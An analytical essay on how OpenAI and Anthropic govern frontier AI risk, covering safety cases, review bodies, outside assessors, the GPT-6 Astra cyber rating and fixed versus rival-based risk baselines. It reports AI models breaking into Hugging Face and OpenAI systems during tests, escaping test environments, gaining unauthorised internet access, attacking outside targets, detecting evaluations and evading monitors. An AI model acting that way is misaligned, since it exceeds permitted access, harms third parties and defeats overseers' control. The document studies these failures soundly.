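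*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), calls them an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers cannot fully predict.

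OpenAI wants structured safety documentation, called a safety case, before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on OpenAI's guidelines, says that a colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case will write a dissent report, which looks for gaps and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan for pausing every affected run.

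The dissent report addresses a weakness of safety cases. People who have spent months on a model can easily assemble evidence that supports releasing it, and a neat argument may make that evidence look more complete than it is. But OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, so they are better evidence of its intentions than of its results.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's staff summarise a model's test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each one, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.

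OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes, such as giving fewer people access. The chief executive, or someone they choose, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

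The advisory group has limited power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. OpenAI states that leadership can make decisions without the group, so the group cannot block a release by withholding a recommendation.

The September guidelines give reviewers more power over training. According to 卜, the senior leaders who review a safety case include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto a training run. The head of safety can therefore stop a run even if everyone else wants to continue, but could be overruled on a release under the Preparedness Framework.

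### How Anthropic decides

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues check the work for weak methods and missing evidence. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether Anthropic's development and release plans can go ahead.

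They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. These two bodies have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis with the release. If such a model is for internal use only, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after recognising that the model is more dangerous.

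### The usual separation of duties

Large companies commonly divide risk management among three groups. In a bank, for example, the managers who approve loans are responsible for the risk of those loans. A separate risk department sets limits and challenges the managers' decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board, so managers cannot easily suppress bad news.

The AI companies separate these duties less clearly. OpenAI's chief executive wants successful products, accepts the remaining risk from them, and has authority over who sits on the group that reviews that risk. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Both companies' boards can provide oversight, but neither framework assigns an internal audit team to check whether a release decision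 was sound.

Some of this overlap is defensible, because few people understand the evidence well enough to judge it, and many of them work on the models. But the company also writes the standard, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed. If someone makes an optimistic mistake at one stage, people at the other stages may not catch it, because they all share the same information and commercial pressures.

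Readers may also find it hard to learn who assesses the risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed the report, saying the team remained.

### Outside reviewers

Except where new laws and agreements require auditors, AI companies largely choose who checks their work and what those people see. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups tested abilities such as deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. Their tests supplement OpenAI's own and can use methods that its staff have not tried, but OpenAI still decides what to do about the results.

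METR's review of four AI companies went further by examining how they used AI internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to private information on how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies approved which private information METR could disclose, so readers cannot see everything that shaped its conclusions.

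Anthropic's rules for outside review of its Risk Reports require reviewers to understand how dangerous-capability tests can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic and have reasons to be candid. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted version and publish their views on the evidence, the reasoning and Anthropic's redactions. The Trust approves the reviewers.

Anthropic must arrange such a review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the conclusions. A model could therefore cross both of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons without requiring an outside review. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to ask for a review in other cases.

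The timing also limits what a reviewer can prevent. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. A critical review could still persuade them to withdraw a model, but it would not necessarily delay the release. Anthropic hopes future reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

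GovAI concluded that Anthropic's Risk Reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. OpenAI began a closer form of outside assessment in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. There they can see problems that a finished report would leave out, although they still depend on OpenAI for access.

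### Staff reports and the annual check

Employees know more than most outside reviewers, and both companies let them report suspected breaches of the frameworks. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises to protect staff from retaliation and updates its board every quarter. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees the full text of each Risk Report, so that many people could object if the public version were misleading. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations, with limits on highly sensitive information.

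About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewers could confirm, for example, that the chief executive received the internal feedback on a Risk Report, but they do not judge whether the report's conclusion is right.

Even a procedural check can uncover problems that affect the evidence. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several failures. It had completed one round of tests three days late, which probably mattered little. More seriously, some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Omitting them can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that none of the failures had created more than minimal risk, but this was again a self-assessment.

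## What has the extra scrutiny changed in practice?

The fullest public record of a frontier framework in use concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It was the first model to come under OpenAI's rules for the Critical level. In the same weeks, OpenAI was dealing with a serious accident involving other models. Some of the delays and new controls that followed came from the framework and some from the accident.

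### The finding of 7 August

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws of every severity that nobody knew about in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

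Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on early tests and expert opinion, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also began to monitor Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training and testing.

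Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI tied the slowdown directly to its framework and acted within about a day of reaching its conclusion, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work.

OpenAI's rule is to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. It is less clear that OpenAI followed this rule to the letter, because it stopped only part of the work. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. One could argue that the controls listed on 7 August were the missing safeguards, or that the rule does not require a full halt when OpenAI merely "cannot rule out"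 that a model has reached Critical. Both readings are defensible, but OpenAI decided which to apply without outside involvement.

### What the accident triggered

During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An unreleased research model carried out most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the models did all this because they were trying to complete the test.

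Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. But in a separate test on 19 July, another internal model from the same family gained administrator access to OpenAI systems.

OpenAI was not running its monitoring for misbehaving models on the research model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A different security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

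After the breach, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, a decision that did not need a capability threshold. *Path to Astra*, the company's later account, puts the pause after the Hugging Face incident and explains that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its training systems. The pause can look like a result of the framework because OpenAI's post of 18 August discusses it alongside the Critical finding.

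The table sorts OpenAI's main steps by what appears to have prompted them.

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one | The breach |
| Paused certain frontier training for two weeks | The breach |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | The Critical finding |
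| Extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools | The Critical finding |
| Restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions at release | The Critical finding |
| Held back a large training run until 28 August | Both |
| Promised to revise the Preparedness Framework | Both |

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and it might have introduced some of them even without the breach. The best evidence that the framework had its own effect is that OpenAI treated Astra differently from its other models. From August, OpenAI required the new monitoring in training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as Sol. After the Critical finding, it required the monitoring for all work with tools, but only for Astra.

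### What the delay and the monitoring cost

At the roughly 20% overhead that OpenAI estimates for its monitoring, a training job that needs 1,000 chips would need about another 200, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. The monitors would take up a sixth of the 1,200 chips in use:

200 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 17%.

Those chips could have gone to research or paying customers, so using them this way is fairly good evidence that the policy change was real. OpenAI also wrote that moving its research to more secure systems had caused great cost and delay, but it has not published a figure for either.

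On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra after setting new safety and security requirements for it. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

### The tests behind the Critical rating

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. In that test, Astra did much better than Sol with far less computation, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported.

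Experts then gave Astra a well-protected browser and operating system to attack. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. All this fits the first condition for Critical quite well, but the condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's public account describes only these two targets. Because OpenAI was deciding to apply stricter rules, reading the evidence too generously was safer than reading it too strictly.

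In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Outsiders therefore learned of the rating and the decision to release the model on the same day, two days before the release.

### How good were the safeguards?

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. So the share of attacks that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

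The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company builds its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts by having other models write attacks that beat earlier GPT models, so older models are bound to do badly on them. However, half the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

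These tests also cover the model without the public product's filters. Someone who made 20 independent attempts on the unfiltered model, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. So the model's refusals are useful but could not justify the release alone. OpenAI relies on filters, account monitoring and restricted access to stop people who keep trying.

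To check whether models act without permission, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face breach. It took the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity evaluation and added decoys, which were tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol, with its production safeguards off, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on such decoys, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks.

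The zero result is encouraging, but it covers only two planted decoys in one unusual kind of task. OpenAI acknowledges that the result does not show Astra would respect every boundary in real use. On 9 September, six days after the release, the company expanded the system card's discussion of these limitations.

The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results from its own test. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. No real systems were at risk, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the institute could not tell how far the result would apply to real systems.

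Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

OpenAI extended its most expensive safeguard, monitoring, to Astra, but the same system card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. This is because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct and it has more control over what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. The evidence for that comes largely from alignment tests, which are harder to trust because Astra often suspects it is being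 tested.

### A limited release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to widen that access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

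The restrictions were a loss for those people, who could have used Astra to find and fix flaws before criminals did. OpenAI expected the safeguards to get in users' way more than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Even so, the framework did not prevent Astra's release. It delayed parts of the model's development, added safeguards and kept the most dangerous functions from most users. These are substantial changes for a company with a commercial reason to release the whole model at once, though much smaller than the word "Critical" might suggest.

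### The danger before release

The Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness in OpenAI's framework, which concentrates on release. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at that level in July. The research model was still in development, so the framework did not require these safeguards for it.

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but did not apply them where they were needed. Dangerous-capability tests often remove a model's usual restraints, so the tests themselves can create risk, and the test environment needs its own protection.

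The accident also reflects badly on ordinary risk management. Its known effects fell far short of what OpenAI counts as severe harm, so preventing it was largely a job for the company's general security work. Stopping the test and investigating after the June alert would have been enough, and that required no theory of unprecedented capabilities. A frontier framework depends on this kind of routine work, because its thresholds can't make up for staff carrying on after a warning.

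OpenAI's investigation found that training may have made the behaviour worse. Some agents had received rewards after getting around broken or missing tools in ways they were not supposed to. This is another reason to start oversight before a model is finished, since the model may already behave this way by the time of a release decision.

In August, OpenAI promised a revised Preparedness Framework, which is meant to cover training as well as deployment. On 28 September, the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and it does not appear to have published the revision by early December. Its November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes its practices but is not the promised revision, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* predates the promise, having come out in May. For now, some of the strongest limits on OpenAI's research are in blog posts, which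 the company can change more easily than a framework with formal thresholds.

### A second alarm

OpenAI seems to have changed how it responds to alerts. In June, staff received an alert during a test and let the test continue. In September, its monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. In response, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

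This is probably the best evidence in the episode that the new controls affected a decision. It is also evidence that containment had failed again, since the model got online before anyone stopped it. OpenAI fixed the gap and does not claim that its isolated environments cannot be breached. It has since tested a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

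More incidents have also come to light. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. In November, California's attorney general announced that the state had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. A rising count is hard to interpret because better monitoring finds incidents that would previously have gone unnoticed.

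OpenAI also held back some later models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders do not know which standard each model had failed to meet, so they cannot tell whether the framework, the lessons of the breach or ordinary product testing caused the delays.

### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar decision more than a year before Astra. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any it had used before. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

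Anthropic added filters that checked conversations in real time for a narrow range of weapons-related help. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are a very large file, so these limits give staff more time to notice a theft. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at the lower level.

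The contrast between the two models makes this a clearer case than Astra. Anthropic launched both at once, and there was no accident like the Hugging Face breach that could also explain why it treated them differently. The rating determined which model got the extra protections. Anthropic added them because it was uncertain whether Opus 4 needed them, so nobody outside the company can say whether it did.

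### A delay that no threshold required

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It argued that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, an argument Axios recalled when OpenAI slowed Astra. Anthropic still delayed a model nine months after dropping the promise.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision, and no threshold in Anthropic's policy required it. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

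This delay is a reason not to measure what frameworks achieve by counting pauses. Anthropic slowed down although no threshold had been triggered, and OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer followed an accident, so companies can evidently stop work for reasons their thresholds don't cover. A framework may still make such decisions easier, because a company that has one also has staff who assess severe risks and a habit of asking whether safeguards are ready, but that influence is hard to prove.

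A long delay for one company can also have little effect on the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Such a small effect is to be expected when the company's other research continues and its competitors keep training. The estimate comes from a model and covers only timing. The benefit could be much greater if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security problem.

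### Looking for harm that did not happen

Outsiders can count the days of a pause, compare refusal rates and see which customers have access to a function, but they cannot observe any attacks that these measures prevented. A period without reported attacks after a release is therefore very weak evidence that the measures worked.

Suppose that a model without extra safeguards had a 10% chance each year of enabling a catastrophic attack, and that safeguards cut this to 5%. That would be an enormous benefit. Yet the chance of getting through the first three months without an attack would be

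0.90^0.25 ≈ 97.4% without the safeguards, and

0.95^0.25 ≈ 98.7% with them.

Three months without a disaster are almost equally likely whether or not the safeguards work. Even several years without one would not settle the question, particularly as companies keep changing both the models and the safeguards.

Less dramatic events would provide more informative evidence. Companies could publish how many serious misuse attempts their monitors stopped, how far each had got, and how often an alert led staff to halt a job. OpenAI's September pause is one example of such a halt. These figures would still include some attackers who would have failed anyway, and would omit everyone the monitors missed.

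## Should a model's risk be judged on its own or against what rivals have released?

To decide whether a model is too dangerous, a developer has to compare it with a baseline. A fixed baseline is the world at a set date, such as 2023, while a marginal baseline is the world today, with rivals' models already on sale. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model needs extra safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum regards that choice as an open question.

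### One model, two results

Suppose a developer runs a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles one step in making a weapon. Their success rate is 4% with the tools of 2023, 18% with the best model a rival now sells, and 20% with the developer's new model. The developer's rule is that a new model may not raise the success rate by more than five percentage points.

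| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the tools of 2023 | 4% | 20% | 16 points | Fails |
| Marginal: the best rival model today | 18% | 20% | 2 points | Passes |

Both results are correct. The fixed comparison measures how much AI has changed what novices can do since 2023, and the marginal comparison measures how much this release would change it.

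A fixed baseline lets people compare models that developers tested years apart, but it can go out of date. If a scientific paper has made the procedure easier since 2023, evaluators may attribute help to the model that came from the paper. The Forum notes that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. It also doubts that a developer could keep to an old standard for long without an industry-wide or international one.

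Marginal risk is harder to measure. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. To tell 4% from 20%, the developer needs about 60 people per group. To tell 18% from 20%, it needs about 6,000. A developer that recruited 60 would probably find no clear difference from the rival's model, and could easily mistake that for evidence of no added risk.

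### How small increases add up

Once a developer has released a model that adds a little risk, its rivals can count that model as part of their own baseline. The Forum calls the result "risk creep". If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total becomes

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 times the starting level,

a rise of 63%. Five more releases would take it past double. A rule that no single release may add more than 10% would never stop this, however long it went on.

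One remedy is to cap the total increase in risk since a fixed date. With a cap of 25%, the first four releases would pass (1.05^4 ≈ 1.22) and the fifth would fail (1.05^5 ≈ 1.28). But the fifth developer may be just as careful as the first, and its model raises the risk by the same proportion. A company that adopted the cap alone could be blocked by its rivals' releases while they carried on, so the cap would work much better as an industry agreement or a law.

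Careless developers make the problem worse. The Forum warns that an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

Judging a model against what rivals have released can also leave nobody responsible. If two companies sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing both would remove the danger. But each company can truthfully argue that withdrawing only its own would change little, because attackers would use the other one.

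### The case for comparing with rivals

In the trial above, withholding the new model would lower attackers' chance of success only from 20% to 18%, because they could still use the rival's model. That is a small gain in safety if it means keeping a useful tool from thousands of scientists. A fixed baseline counts the whole 16-point increase against the new model, even though withholding it would remove only two points.

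The argument for judging a model against its rivals is strongest when a rival has released its model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies or force their owners to use filters. It is weaker when the rival keeps control of its model, because the rival could soon fix a bad safeguard. A developer that had relaxed its own safeguards in the meantime would then have the less protected model.

The argument also assumes that attackers can swap one model for another. That is often true of misuse, but much less so of harm that an AI system causes by itself. Suppose two companies each run a 1% chance a year that their own systems cause a disaster, and the two chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is

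1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%.

If one company stops, the chance falls to 1%, provided the other does not take greater risks as a result. So a rival's recklessness is a poor excuse for weak controls on a company's own AI systems.

### The clauses on rivals

In June 2025, the Forum compared how its members' frameworks dealt with this problem. Google and Meta have since revised theirs.

| Company | What it took into account | What the comparison could change |
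|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's released system with similar abilities and no comparable protections | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google | Whether other developers adopt similar protections, and what widely available models can do | Whether Google follows its own protocols, and how strong its security must be |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including models with open weights | How much added ability Microsoft attributes to a model |
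| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Whether an outcome counts as "net new" |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | Whether a model gives "material" extra help |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to lowering its requirements. It had to confirm rigorously that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, admit the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause still appears to apply, since OpenAI has promised a new framework but not yet published one. Even with these conditions, standards at every company could fall well below where they started if each stays only slightly ahead of the least careful one.

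Google's clause was looser, allowing it to adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This condition would be easy to meet, and a short record without demonstrated harm is weak evidence that a model is safe.

The timing of the comparison also matters. At OpenAI, a rival's release affects the safeguards for a model the company has already classified as dangerous. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon use the comparison to help decide how dangerous a model is, so a rival's release could keep the model from reaching a threshold at all. Outsiders would then be less likely to learn that the company had relied on the comparison.

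Some companies combine a fixed baseline with a comparison to rivals. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but its clause on safeguards refers to rivals' current systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps a fixed date in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, comparing what a team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date for capabilities prevents a dangerous model from looking ordinary because rival models are dangerous too. The company can then argue openly about which safeguards make sense in the current market.

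### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a promise about its own models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready, whatever other developers did.

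The promise always had an exception, which GovAI traced through the earlier versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic reconsider its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would still have to keep stronger safeguards than that developer and press the US government to act.

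So by 2025, one careless competitor could have been enough to release Anthropic from its strictest requirements, but the company would have had to invoke the exception and explain why.

### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and a list of what it recommends for the whole industry.

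The gap between the lists is wide for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. On its own, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends that the industry protect models against much stronger attackers, with security at roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy presented this stronger security as the company's own commitment but never clearly defined the standard.

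Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

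This argument goes further than the claim that attackers will use another model. It depends on two assumptions, that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front of the AI race and that Anthropic's presence there improves safety more than it speeds up the race. Both may be true, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to believe them.

The new policy includes commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In the current version they read, in summary:

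| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
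| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. Anthropic gave this same situation as its reason for the rewrite.

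The table has a second gap. Suppose Anthropic built a model that could help a team create a new biological weapon, and no competitor was close to building a similar model. Anthropic would have no commitment to delay it unless it also crossed the threshold for automated research. The collective action argument cannot justify this gap, because there would be no competitor to fall behind.

Anthropic can still do more than the table requires. In April 2026, after questions from readers, it clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. In its current policy, Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover.

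### The approval rule

Anthropic also requires its Risk Report to cover more if it finds that the industry's models pose a high risk in absolute terms and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers. The report must then cover, among other things, how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

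If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the two executives who usually decide. This makes it harder for the executives to excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival. But Anthropic decides whether the comparison played a "major role", and a report that rated the absolute risk as low would not need the comparison or the extra approval. The executives therefore have a small incentive to prefer the more reassuring assessment.

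### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. According to GovAI, Karnofsky stressed how much work even the existing protections had taken, and argued that the highest level of security on RAND's scale was not currently possible. Karnofsky also thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. On this view, a unilateral promise to meet such standards could become a promise to stop for a very long time while others continued.

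A pause might also fail to persuade anyone else. When Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not show whether the weapons risk was low or high. A company that stopped all development on such inconclusive evidence would bear all the disadvantages of stopping, and governments and competitors might conclude that it was overreacting.

Critics answered that the promise had value even if Anthropic might never have kept it. GovAI pointed out that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A pause would have been a believable warning because Anthropic would have sacrificed so much by pausing. A published report in which the company acknowledges high risk but defends the release is unlikely to have the same effect.

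Some critics also lost trust in Anthropic. GovAI wrote that the company had let people believe the promise was binding and had not corrected them. Another worry was that other developers, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would now weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

The timing gave critics another reason for suspicion. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold. But Anthropic had already promised to report on the sabotage risk of its strongest new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

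GovAI's view of the rewrite was rather negative at first but became more favourable. It considered three options for Anthropic. Keeping the promise and pausing would have meant falling behind. Keeping it and then using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to play down the extra risk from its models. GovAI preferred the third option, dropping the promise openly and adding other measures. It also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing protections.

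That argument is persuasive about honesty, but it does not show that Anthropic had to give up so much. GovAI itself suggested relatively undemanding unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic could also have kept its promise to delay for cases where it was clearly ahead on any dangerous ability, including biological weapons.

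Anthropic instead added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These are real steps, although starting the projects is much easier than achieving the security they are meant to provide.

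### The first test of the new commitments

In November 2026, Anthropic came close to having to apply its commitments on competitors. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said in a 10 November amendment to its share filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

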